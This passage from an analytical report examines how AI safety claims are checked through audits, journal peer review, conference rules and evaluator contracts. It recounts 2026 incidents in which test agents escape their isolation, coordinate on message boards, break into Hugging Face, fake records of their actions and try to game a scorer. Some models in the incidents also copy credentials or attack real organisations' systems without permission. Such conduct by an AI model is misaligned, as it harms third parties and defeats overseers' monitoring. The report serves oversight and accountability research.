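Brundage and colleagues warn that an evaluator who tests only one component can wrongly conclude that the whole system is safe. A model may pass every test while the company leaves its weights poorly protected or ignores warnings from its own staff. Under their proposal, auditors would therefore examine the company's computing hardware and how it makes decisions, as well as its models and software.

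Readers can use the four levels of assurance to judge how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as the starting point for all frontier AI. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and consider company-wide risks more broadly. At the third and fourth levels, auditors take progressively less for granted, until they can rule out significant deception.

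When they wrote in January 2026 that current practice peaked at the first level, METR's two projects had not yet begun. Both later went beyond that level in some respects.

| Feature of an audit | The four-company pilot | The assessment at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds of risk | No, mainly unintended behaviour by internal agents | No, mainly the pace of AI research |
| The company as a whole | Partly: internal use and monitoring of AI | Partly: progress and its causes |
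| Deep non-public access | Internal models, their reasoning and company information | Extensive data and interviews, but no unreleased models |
| Little reliance on company statements | Partly, because METR ran its own tests | Weak, because Anthropic produced most of the data |
| Evaluator controls the conclusions | Yes | Yes |
| Company cannot suppress evidence | No: silent exit and redactions | No: redactions |

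By these criteria, the Anthropic assessment reached the second level on access but not on breadth or independence from the company's own data. The pilot did better on independent testing and worse on accountability. Neither came close to ruling out deception, and METR didn't claim that either had.

Brundage and colleagues accept redaction but propose ways to limit how much it weakens scrutiny. The public could get a summary while the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators received the full report. Under this arrangement, a regulator could have judged whether Anthropic had redacted anything important. They suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to a few members of the audit team under a strict confidentiality agreement, which resembles how METR already works.

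They also want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw it automatically when one of them no longer holds. METR's finding of low risk applied to Anthropic's models as of 15 July, but it appeared on 5 November, after the company had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Under this proposal, the arrival of a much stronger model could have invalidated the finding before it was published. Continuous monitoring would help fill such gaps, and an embedded team is better placed to do it than one that visits a few times a year.

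The largest gap is the lack of an independent body to oversee the evaluators. Financial auditors in the United States answer to a board that sets standards and can punish bad work. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an AI auditor's accreditation. They also call for standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and for waiting periods when people move between auditing and industry. Three of the paper's co-authors worked at METR and others at Apollo Research, so some of the people proposing these rules would have to follow them. For now, a company can choose its own evaluators, negotiate what they may publish and set the criteria for their independence, as Anthropic did in October.

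## Journals and conferences

An AI company can choose its own evaluators, but scientists who submit a paper to a journal can't choose who judges it. The editor sends the paper to referees, a few independent researchers in the field, who list errors, missing evidence and overstated conclusions. The scientists must revise the paper or explain why they won't, and the editor can refuse to publish it.

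Companies have practical reasons to publish system cards without peer review. Journal review takes months, and companies want to release the card with the model. Referees would want to see evidence the company keeps private for security or commercial reasons. Reviewing a card of more than 200 pages is also a lot of work for volunteer referees. Companies can also sell their models without the peer-reviewed papers that academics need for their careers.

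Peer reviewers mostly judge the evidence submitted to them and seldom repeat an experiment. Even if an editor rejected a paper, the company could still release the model it describes.

### DeepSeek-R1 in Nature

The document DeepSeek released with R1 in January 2025 contained no safety evaluations. On 17 September, Nature published a revised version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI Team, 2025). R1 was thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025).

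After the referees' comments, DeepSeek toned down descriptions that made the model sound human and added details about its training data and safety. The supplement to the Nature paper includes a safety report of about eleven pages. DeepSeek may have planned some of the report anyway, but the referees probably prompted at least part of it.

The report gives results for R1 alone and for R1 with the filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service. The filter looks for risky keywords in each conversation. If it finds any, another DeepSeek model checks the answer against 11 written standards, and the system can retract it.

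| Test | R1 alone | R1 with filter | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to DeepSeek's 1,120 test questions | 25.2% | 8.5% | 10.7% | 22.0% |
| Unsafe answers when a jailbreak accompanies the question | 85.9% | 4.3% | 26.2% | 30.4% |
| Safety score on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests (higher is safer) | 35.0% | 89.3% | 83.3% | 72.7% |

Anyone who downloads R1 gets the model without the filter, and people had downloaded it from Hugging Face 10.9 million times by September 2025. DeepSeek reported that without it, R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of the jailbreak prompts, a worse result than most companies publish about their own products. This is consistent with CAISI's jailbreak tests of an updated R1. DeepSeek advises developers who use R1 in their own services to add a similar filter.

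The supplement describes R1's safety more favourably than its results justify. DeepSeek writes that R1 performs "exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour. R1 gave unsafe answers to only 6.6% of these questions with the filter, but to 28.9% without it, the worst result of the six models compared. DeepSeek also writes that all the models refused more often under jailbreaks, but R1's refusal rate fell from 5.6% to 1.9%, the only one to fall. Both statements remained after peer review. Nature publishes supplements without editing them, which may be why.

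The report's tests measure how often R1 gives harmful or offensive answers, in up to 50 languages. None measures whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, so the referees had no claims about dangerous abilities to examine. Such claims are central to the system cards of Anthropic and OpenAI.

### What the referees could not check

Media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models. In the supplement, the company acknowledges that some web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

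The referees could not directly verify DeepSeek's claim that it had not used OpenAI's examples, because DeepSeek did not publish the training data. One of them, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, said he couldn't be completely sure the claim was true, but he was inclined to believe it because other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method suggested that it works without those examples. Those attempts were better evidence for the claim than anything in the manuscript.

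DeepSeek was more forthcoming about whether R1 had seen its test questions in training. It had removed training texts that shared a sequence of ten words or word fragments with a test question or solution, including about six million texts in mathematics. It acknowledges that this method misses paraphrased questions, so older benchmarks may still be contaminated. It also tested R1 on a 2025 mathematics competition held after the January document came out. R1 solved 75% of the problems, compared with 80% for OpenAI's o1, which is good evidence that its mathematical ability doesn't come only from memorizing answers.

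Peer review didn't settle how to interpret R1's written reasoning either. Another referee, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, praised DeepSeek for opening its work to inspection. But he told Science News that he doubts the written reasoning shows how the model reaches its answers (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*, 2025). DeepSeek rewarded everything R1 wrote on the way to a correct answer, including detours and dead ends. If he is right, that also weakens safety evaluations in which testers read a model's reasoning for signs of bad intentions.

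A researcher in AI governance later published a critical review of the paper in another journal and explained the criticism in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover of Nature?* The researcher objects that DeepSeek discloses too little about where its data came from, how it collected them and whether it had the right to use them. The researcher also objects that the safety tests are static, while real attackers adapt. DeepSeek did use 2,232 jailbreak templates, but they were fixed in advance, so the second objection is fair.

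The disclosures were still useful to others. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* draws on the supplement and quotes its account of the training data. Readers can also see DeepSeek's exchange with the referees, which came out with the paper. Nature now automatically publishes referee reports and authors' replies for every accepted research paper submitted since 16 June 2025 (Nature, 2025). System cards have no comparable record of reviewers' questions and the company's answers.

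Other leading developers have not visibly followed DeepSeek's example with their flagship models. The safety work that journals review is usually research on a particular problem. For example, *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley et al.), which *Nature* reviewed, found that models trained to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to a range of other prompts. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples deliberately asked for insecure code. The finding matters to anyone who trains a model, but the referees weren't judging a company's claim that a particular model is safe.

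### GPT-4 and the bar exam

Peer review is not known to have corrected a safety claim in any frontier AI company's report. The clearest correction published in a journal concerns a capability claim from 2023.

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated US bar exam with a score in the top 10% of test takers. Newspapers and legal scholars repeated the figure widely. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that OpenAI's technical report cites no source for the figure, although it documents the percentiles for other exams. The body that writes the bar exam doesn't publish percentiles.

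The researchers who gave GPT-4 the bar exam reported a percentile close to the 90th in a footnote to an early draft of their paper, using a chart from "a recent exam administration". GPT-4's score of 298 out of 400 is close to the 90th percentile on a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois. But most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. GPT-4's percentile is much lower when it is compared with other groups.

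| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile overall | On the essays |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's claim | About 90th | Not given |
| Everyone who took the exam in July | 68th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th or 48th | 15th |

The July figure comes directly from an Illinois chart. The figures for first-time candidates and people who passed are less certain, because Martínez had to estimate the distribution of scores from published averages, assuming a bell curve. He reran the multiple-choice half of the exam and got the score OpenAI had reported, but he questioned how the original researchers had graded the essays.

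The original researchers reject his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* The right percentile depends partly on the group one wants to compare GPT-4 with. But OpenAI had called its percentiles conservative estimates, and comparing GPT-4 with mostly repeat candidates produces a generous one.

The peer-reviewed article also has a small error of the kind that referees and editors are supposed to catch. In his abstract, Martínez puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile of people who passed, but in his table he puts it at the 45th. The difference doesn't affect his argument.

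### A proposal for NeurIPS

A conference could ask for better evidence even if companies never submit their system cards to it. In a May 2026 position paper, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that NeurIPS, a leading peer-reviewed machine-learning conference, set stricter rules for papers that make safety claims about frontier models. NeurIPS has changed the field's habits before by introducing a reproducibility checklist in 2019, which other major conferences adopted.

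Authors would list every safety claim in their paper with the evidence needed to evaluate it. They would also state which model version they tested, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and how uncertain the result is. They would then assign each claim to one of three tiers.

| Tier | Who sees the evidence | What the authors may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone, with enough detail to repeat the test | Whatever the evidence supports |
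| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors; the public gets a summary | A strong conclusion with stated qualifications |
| Restricted | Nobody outside | Background only: the claim can't show that a model is below a threshold or justify its release |

The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the threshold in the EU's AI law. They would also apply to any paper that reports tests of certain dangerous abilities, such as autonomous hacking, whatever the model's size. This second condition is meant to stop companies from avoiding the rules with a small but dangerous model.

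NeurIPS would start with the checklist, which needs no secret material. In the second year, it would try out a panel of five to seven people on at most five papers. In the third, it would label accepted papers by tier and could reject a paper whose authors had claimed secrecy in bad faith.

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the panel's work with an invented paper that claims a model stays below a threshold for help with weapons. The panel accepts the claim but adds three caveats: the automated grader disagreed with human graders about 8% of the time, the model was tested without tools, and nobody checked whether it recognised that it was being tested. The paper also reports 90 days of use without growing problems. Because outsiders can't inspect those records, this claim goes into the restricted tier and can't help justify a release. METR gave some weight to a similar record when it reviewed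 Claude Opus 4.6, although it relied on public reports.

### Misuse, trade secrets and empty conferences

The most obvious objection to publishing the details of a weapons test is that they could help someone build a weapon. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that a small panel can check the details in confidence, as ethics boards do with patients' records. If even that is too dangerous, whoever made the safety claim has to weaken it. This is a good answer if the panel can keep the details secret and knows enough to judge the test.

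The proposal covers trade secrets in less detail. It cites the ACM, a professional society for computer scientists, which lets reviewers inspect proprietary material without making it public. The proposal would also let a single reviewer handle proprietary test methods that pose no danger. But only misuse, security, privacy and legal risks qualify a claim for the controlled tier, so commercial harm does not. Anthropic redacted METR's autumn assessment on the grounds that the evidence could help competitors. It is unclear whether NeurIPS would accept that reason under the proposed rules.

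Stricter rules could also drive companies away from conferences. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies already combine public reports with private disclosure and would only need to put these into a standard format. They add that if a company can't show its evidence even to a confidential panel, readers learn something about the claim. They also expect companies to keep submitting papers, because peer review gives their work a legitimacy that publishing on a company website doesn't.

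That expectation is reasonable for research on training methods, which companies often present at conferences, but much less so for system cards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already publish their most important safety claims and release their models without going through NeurIPS. The proposal would improve some research papers, but a company could avoid it by keeping a claim in its system card.

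The panel might also lack the time to find serious problems. Vishwarupe and colleagues budget 40 to 60 hours per paper for the whole panel. METR spent roughly twenty times as long on its assessment at Anthropic and still had to rely on the company's own measurements. A panel has a narrower task, but 60 hours would be barely enough to check a claim with as much evidence behind it as Anthropic's biology verdict on Mythos 5.1.

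People who know enough to serve on the panel often have ties to the companies. The proposal would exclude anyone who had recently received money from the company or written a paper with its researchers in the past five years. These rules would make the panel more independent than most current evaluators, but would shrink an already small pool of experts.

### Eight months for a paper, ten weeks for a model

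Peer review is slow compared with the pace at which companies release models.

| | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First public version, January 2025 | Publication in Nature, 17 September 2025 | About 8 months |
| Bar exam re-analysis | Preprint, 18 May 2023 | Journal publication, 30 March 2024 | About 10 months |
| Claude Mythos | Version 5.1, 1 September 2026 | Version 5.2, 9 November 2026 | 10 weeks |

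The times in the first two rows start from the paper's first public version, not the day the journal received it. Two papers are also too few to establish an average. NeurIPS is no faster for most authors, because it accepts papers once a year and the conference takes place months later.

If Anthropic had submitted the Mythos 5.1 card to a journal on release day and review had taken as long as it did for the R1 paper, the reviewed version would appear around May 2027. At the pace of autumn 2026, Anthropic would have released three newer versions by then. It also released Opus 5.5 between the two Mythos models. DeepSeek had already released an updated R1 and a newer model, V3.1, by the time Nature published the R1 paper.

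Preprints avoid much of this delay. Martínez posted his criticism of the bar exam figure as a preprint 65 days after GPT-4's launch, and the peer-reviewed version appeared in a journal more than ten months later. For a safety claim, the early version would usually matter more, because the model is already in use.

Peer review could contribute more by examining the tests themselves, since companies use the same test on one model after another. For example, a journal could spend eight months reviewing Dyno Therapeutics' RNA task and the thresholds Anthropic set for it, and its findings would still apply to the next model.

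## Errors that came to light through incidents

Outside reviewers and testers mostly see what a company chooses to show them, but an incident can expose a failure in work no outsider was examining. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July and published its findings five weeks later in a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

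### What OpenAI had published

OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 system card on 9 July, after agents had reached the internet from the test environment. The first of the card's six main points was that, in testing, the models could not "carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". OpenAI therefore rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" in cybersecurity, below "Critical".

The card was less reassuring about the model's behaviour, reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users had asked for more often than its predecessor did, though still rarely. In one internal case, it searched for stored login credentials and copied them to another machine without permission. The UK AI Security Institute found that the model tried to cheat in 12% of samples in its cyber tests. On one impossible task, the model used credentials to run code on an outside service, which set off a security alert at the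 institute. The card presented this episode only as an example of attempted cheating, but the July incident involved the same kinds of behaviour on a far larger scale.

The outside testers had worked with GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the agents in the July attack ran on a different model. OpenAI had trained that model in May and June for internal research and never meant to release it, so no system card covered it. The GPT-5.6 Sol card's summaries of work by METR, Irregular, Apollo Research and the UK institute also don't describe any test of whether agents on separate tasks would find one another and cooperate.

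METR had come closest to a warning with its four-company pilot on rogue deployments, but the pilot ended in March, before this model existed.

### From a note in May to a break-in in July

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model receives a known software flaw and must use it to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access, but the agents shared an internal server for installing software and used it to post messages to one another.

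| Date in 2026 | Inside OpenAI | In public |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking others for a missing file | |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server; an internal team notices such activity around this time | |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the server | METR publishes its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board; they let the test continue | |
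| 4–7 July | The server fails, OpenAI rebuilds it, and cyber tests resume | |
| 8–9 July | Agents reach the internet again and build a new message board | OpenAI publishes the GPT-5.6 card |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19–21 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents to the intrusion | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

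According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. On 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew of its own part in it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

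OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. In the most striking case, on 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The leaders who handled the server failure a week later did not know about the board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, but the agents had a new board two days after the repair.

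This history also undermines the reassurance METR drew from OpenAI's internal monitoring when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring had caught real incidents, but the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the ExploitGym evaluations. METR could not have detected that gap from the incidents OpenAI chose to share, a limit it acknowledged at the time.

### Six days with the transcripts

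OpenAI let three researchers investigate the attack, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at the company over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The result was METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, a small share of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, had used the main message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but might help the group.

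Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. OpenAI reports that none of its models had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other.

METR's access improved because its researchers complained about gaps in the data. On the first visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that can make the agents look more single-minded than they were. After the complaint, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts of agents that had used the board, bringing the total to about 1,300. The researchers then traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their authors and estimated that the transcripts covered well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, measured by agent, though parts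 of many transcripts were missing.

Other limits remained:

- OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the events of May, the later attack on its own systems, its safeguards and its response.
- The researchers could not run the internal model or search OpenAI's systems themselves.
- OpenAI could redact non-public information. It allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had more than a hundred.
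- METR acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions.

The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse most of the material. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's disguised change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. The researchers saw no sign that the model lied to them but weren't confident that they would have noticed. The counts of messages and agents are probably more reliable than the descriptions of motives, because the researchers could check the counts against the raw data more easily.

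Weeks earlier, METR had called for independent investigations that would also trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and judge the developer's planned fixes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months. The investigation at OpenAI was much narrower and established what the agents did over a few days in July. The public has only OpenAI's account of why the model had learned to behave this way and why staff missed the warnings, though much of that account is unflattering to the company, which makes it more believable.

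### Where OpenAI and METR disagree

OpenAI and METR published their reports on the same day. METR had not seen OpenAI's report, and checking it was outside the investigation's scope. The reports agree on the main events and on which model drove them, but differ on two points that matter for safety testing.

The first is the agents' motive. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the agents as trying to steal solutions to their tasks. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had a way to produce the correct flags, but they expected the scorer to reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI partly supports METR's finding in its summary, where it says that many agents continued the attack days after they had found the right flag. Trying to fool the scorer is a bigger problem than stealing answers,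 because it can make any test score meaningless, while a company can protect its tests against theft by hiding the answers better.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the attack could not have improved their scores. In the GPT-5.6 card, however, OpenAI says that an ExploitGym result counts only if a judge confirms that the model used the intended flaw. OpenAI may have used a different setup for the card, which lists 869 tasks instead of 898. If it used the July setup, the card's description was false in a way that readers could not have detected.

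The reports also conflict on whether the agents altered the records of their actions. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained faked actions, in which the record showed one command while the agent ran another. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Both statements can be true only if OpenAI's monitors read different records from the ones OpenAI gave METR, but METR guessed that a proper scorer would have used records like those it received.

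OpenAI also now claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI had used hindsight from the incident to improve the monitors it used in its investigation. If the deployed system includes the same improvements, the result is weak evidence that it would catch something unfamiliar. OpenAI's planned fixes were outside the scope of METR's report, so the report doesn't support the claim.

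OpenAI made substantial changes. It paused some training and tightened the isolation of its tests. It also now requires monitoring of models' reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or evaluated with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Test environments at Anthropic and the UK institute

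OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. On 30 July it reported three incidents, across six runs, in which models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

*Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. That was untrue. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, so working with an outside organisation had helped to create the error.

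In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as a fictional one in the exercise. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, according to eWeek's *Claude AI Models Compromised Real Systems After Test Environment Was Misconfigured*. The model had been told that its target was simulated and was following instructions when it attacked, so the incident is weaker evidence of misalignment than the one at OpenAI. But one model kept going after there were signs in its transcript that the organisation might be real.

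The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government tester, had a similar failure. On 28 July it noticed unusual data transfers from its systems. In 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test, agents had acted against real people and organisations without permission. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that in this case the institute had deliberately given the models internet access, as it does, along with disabling some safety filters, to see what models can do. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI had not expected behaviour this severe.

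### False, beside the point, or never tested

These failures call for different remedies. An outsider with enough access can catch a false claim by checking it. A claim that is true but concerns the wrong thing will pass that check, so a reviewer has to ask what it leaves out. Checking doesn't help when nobody has tested for a risk, because there is no claim to check.

| What people had claimed or assumed | What the incident revealed | Kind of failure |
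|---|---|---|
| Claude had no internet access in Anthropic's tests | It did in some of them | False claim |
| OpenAI's agents were isolated from one another and the internet | They had got around both restrictions by late May | False claim |
| GPT-5.6 Sol could not attack hardened targets on its own in tests | A group of agents, mostly running on another model, did so | True claim about the wrong thing |
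| OpenAI's internal monitoring caught misbehaviour | It did not cover the ExploitGym evaluations | True claim about the wrong thing |
| No published claim about agents on separate tasks joining forces | About 700 joined an attack | Risk nobody had tested |
| The UK institute's test could safely run with open internet access | Agents took harmful actions in 10 of 122 runs | Risk nobody had tested at this severity |

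The third row is the most debatable, because GPT-5.6 Sol did take part in the Hugging Face attack, and one of its agents ran code on a production server by reproducing another agent's method. This may not refute the card, since only about 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and a model that can reuse a method from a message board can't necessarily invent one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* again rated the model as High, which is defensible for a single model. The definition of "Critical" also concerns what one model can do, and it doesn't clearly cover a thousand agents that share their discoveries.

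The danger may have been foreseeable even though nobody had tested for it. In April, Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview escaped from a sandbox and reached the internet when told to try, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). The cooperation between agents was less expected. Even one of the investigators was surprised by the attack, as described in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

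### Incidents don't give an error rate

The public hears about only some incidents, so counting them doesn't show how often safety claims are wrong. The break-in at Hugging Face had an outside victim that noticed it and disclosed it. OpenAI's agents had been reaching the internet since May, and an internal team knew of some cases, but the public learned of this only after the July attack.

Companies also find more incidents when they search more thoroughly. Anthropic searched its files only after OpenAI's disclosure, and its first search missed the January incident with an early version of Opus 4.6. A developer that never searches has no incidents to report, so it may look safer than one that does. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing.

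The available rates are not comparable either. Anthropic's first search found incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The UK institute found them in about one run in 12, nearly 2,000 times as often. The institute examined a single test in which it had deliberately given its agents internet access, while Anthropic searched a large mix of runs in which access was merely possible. Both figures are rates of harmful runs, and nobody has counted how many safety claims in system cards were wrong.

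## Incentives of companies, evaluators and independent researchers

What a company stands to gain or lose partly determines how hard it searches for its own failures and how much it publishes about them. Outsiders have incentives too. An evaluator who criticises a company may not get access to its next model, and an academic who spends a month confirming a published score gains little from it.

### Why a company would invite criticism

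A developer wants its safety report to be favourable and ready on launch day. After a serious finding, it may have to retrain the model or delay its release while competitors keep releasing theirs. Developers also want to withhold details that would help competitors, which is the reason Anthropic gave for redacting METR's autumn assessment.

Outsiders can't test this explanation, because the same redactions would hide anything embarrassing. But Anthropic had no obvious reason to hide the acceleration itself. A company about to list its shares might be happy for investors to learn that its models were improving twice as fast as before. Brinsa points out that in September Anthropic's chief executive had already named AI building the next generation of AI as his first concern. Anthropic also let METR publish the finding that its August report had understated the acceleration. Fear of helping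 rivals is therefore a believable motive for the redactions.

Companies gain from credible checks because their own assurances count for little. Anthropic writes that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". So it shows the information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. This helps Anthropic only if readers believe the evaluators would also have published unfavorable conclusions. A company that can block a report loses much of the benefit of a favorable one, so a careful company has a reason to give up some control over publication, while a less careful company has a reason to avoid outside evaluation.

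### From approval to redaction

Since 2025, companies have given up some control over what METR publishes. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5, but it did not need approval for its public report on the four-company pilot of early 2026.

Jurkovic and colleagues published their review of Anthropic's misalignment argument in October 2026, but under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. The reviewers expected different terms for future work.

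Anthropic had announced a new arrangement five days earlier. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that six METR employees had moved into the company's offices and that Anthropic couldn't veto their publications. The headline's further claim that the company won't be able to silence them is too strong, because Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

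The table sets METR's terms beside those of other evaluators.

| Engagement | Payment and free computing | Editing and veto | Redaction | Disclosing redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5, August 2025 | Unpaid, free access | OpenAI had to approve the report | Possible through approval | A METR employee later described some omissions |
| METR's four-company pilot, early 2026 | Unpaid, free tokens | No approval of the public report, but companies could leave silently | Any non-public information about the company | METR noted only those it judged highly relevant |
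| METR on Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Unpaid, free access | Anthropic could edit, METR approved the final text | Possible through editing | Unclear |
| Jurkovic and colleagues of METR, October 2026, on older terms | Unpaid | Anthropic had a veto | Any part of the review | METR stated that there were none |
| METR's embedded team, from October 2026 | Unpaid, with office space and equipment | No veto | Certain sensitive findings | Part of METR's stated approach |
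| METR on acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Unpaid, free tokens | METR controlled its conclusions | Any non-public information | Yes, and whether findings depended on them |
| Accenture at Anthropic, from September 2026 | Anthropic pays | No reporting standards yet | Unclear | Unclear |
| Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular on GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Probably paid | OpenAI chose the excerpts for its card | Possible through that choice | Unclear |
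| CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute on GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | No financial ties | OpenAI chose the excerpts for its card | Possible through that choice | Unclear |

A broad enough right to redact can have an effect similar to a veto. Under the November terms, Anthropic couldn't stop METR from reporting its conclusions, but it could remove the evidence for them. The narrower right in the October announcement should leave more evidence in place, depending on what counts as sensitive. If information about compute and training counts as sensitive, Anthropic could still remove much of what a reader needs to judge how fast its models are improving.

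The right to disclose redactions stops a company from removing evidence unnoticed. But METR writes that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information it had agreed to withhold.

A company's redactions are easier to check in its own report than in an evaluator's. An evaluator that has read the company's full text, as METR had for its reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports, can tell readers whether a redacted passage matters. No second outsider can do this when the company redacts the evaluator's report.

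### What an evaluator stands to lose

METR takes no money from AI companies, but much of its work depends on their cooperation. In a progress report that was also an appeal to donors, METR (2025) wrote that each of its main workstreams could use about $5 million in 2026. One of these was a new programme of regular risk assessments in partnership with AI companies. Even with donors' funding, the programme could go ahead only if companies agreed to take part.

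METR has been unusually frank about the effects of this dependence. In the pilot, it contested redactions only when it had strong reasons to, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim. METR also says that companies removed some interesting details supporting its main claims, and that readers were not told because it made a subjective judgement that the details were not important enough to its conclusions. A reader commented under METR's announcement that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

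Companies' ability to leave silently could have biased the pilot's public report even if METR had full control over the wording. Suppose eight companies join, four receive a damaging private report, and two of those four leave. The public report then covers six companies, a third of which have serious problems, although the true share was half. This can happen without anyone lying, and a reader who doesn't know how many companies joined can't correct for it.

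Evaluators also have an incentive to sound alarmed. When METR wrote that it couldn't settle the risk from GPT-5.6 Sol without deep access to OpenAI's systems, the flyingpenguin blog post *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down* objected that METR was presenting a sixty-year-old problem as new. The post argues that a danger that is new, urgent and invisible from outside justifies more access and a permanent role for the evaluator. But the events of July supported METR's point about access. OpenAI's reasoning monitors weren't running on the tests from which its agents escaped, and no outsider could have discovered this by testing the model.

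Confidentiality also limits who can check an evaluator's work. METR's policy sorts information about models, funding and relationships with AI companies into six levels of secrecy (METR, 2026). At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Companies would probably not share such models without this secrecy, but it prevents most of METR's staff from checking their colleagues' work on the models.

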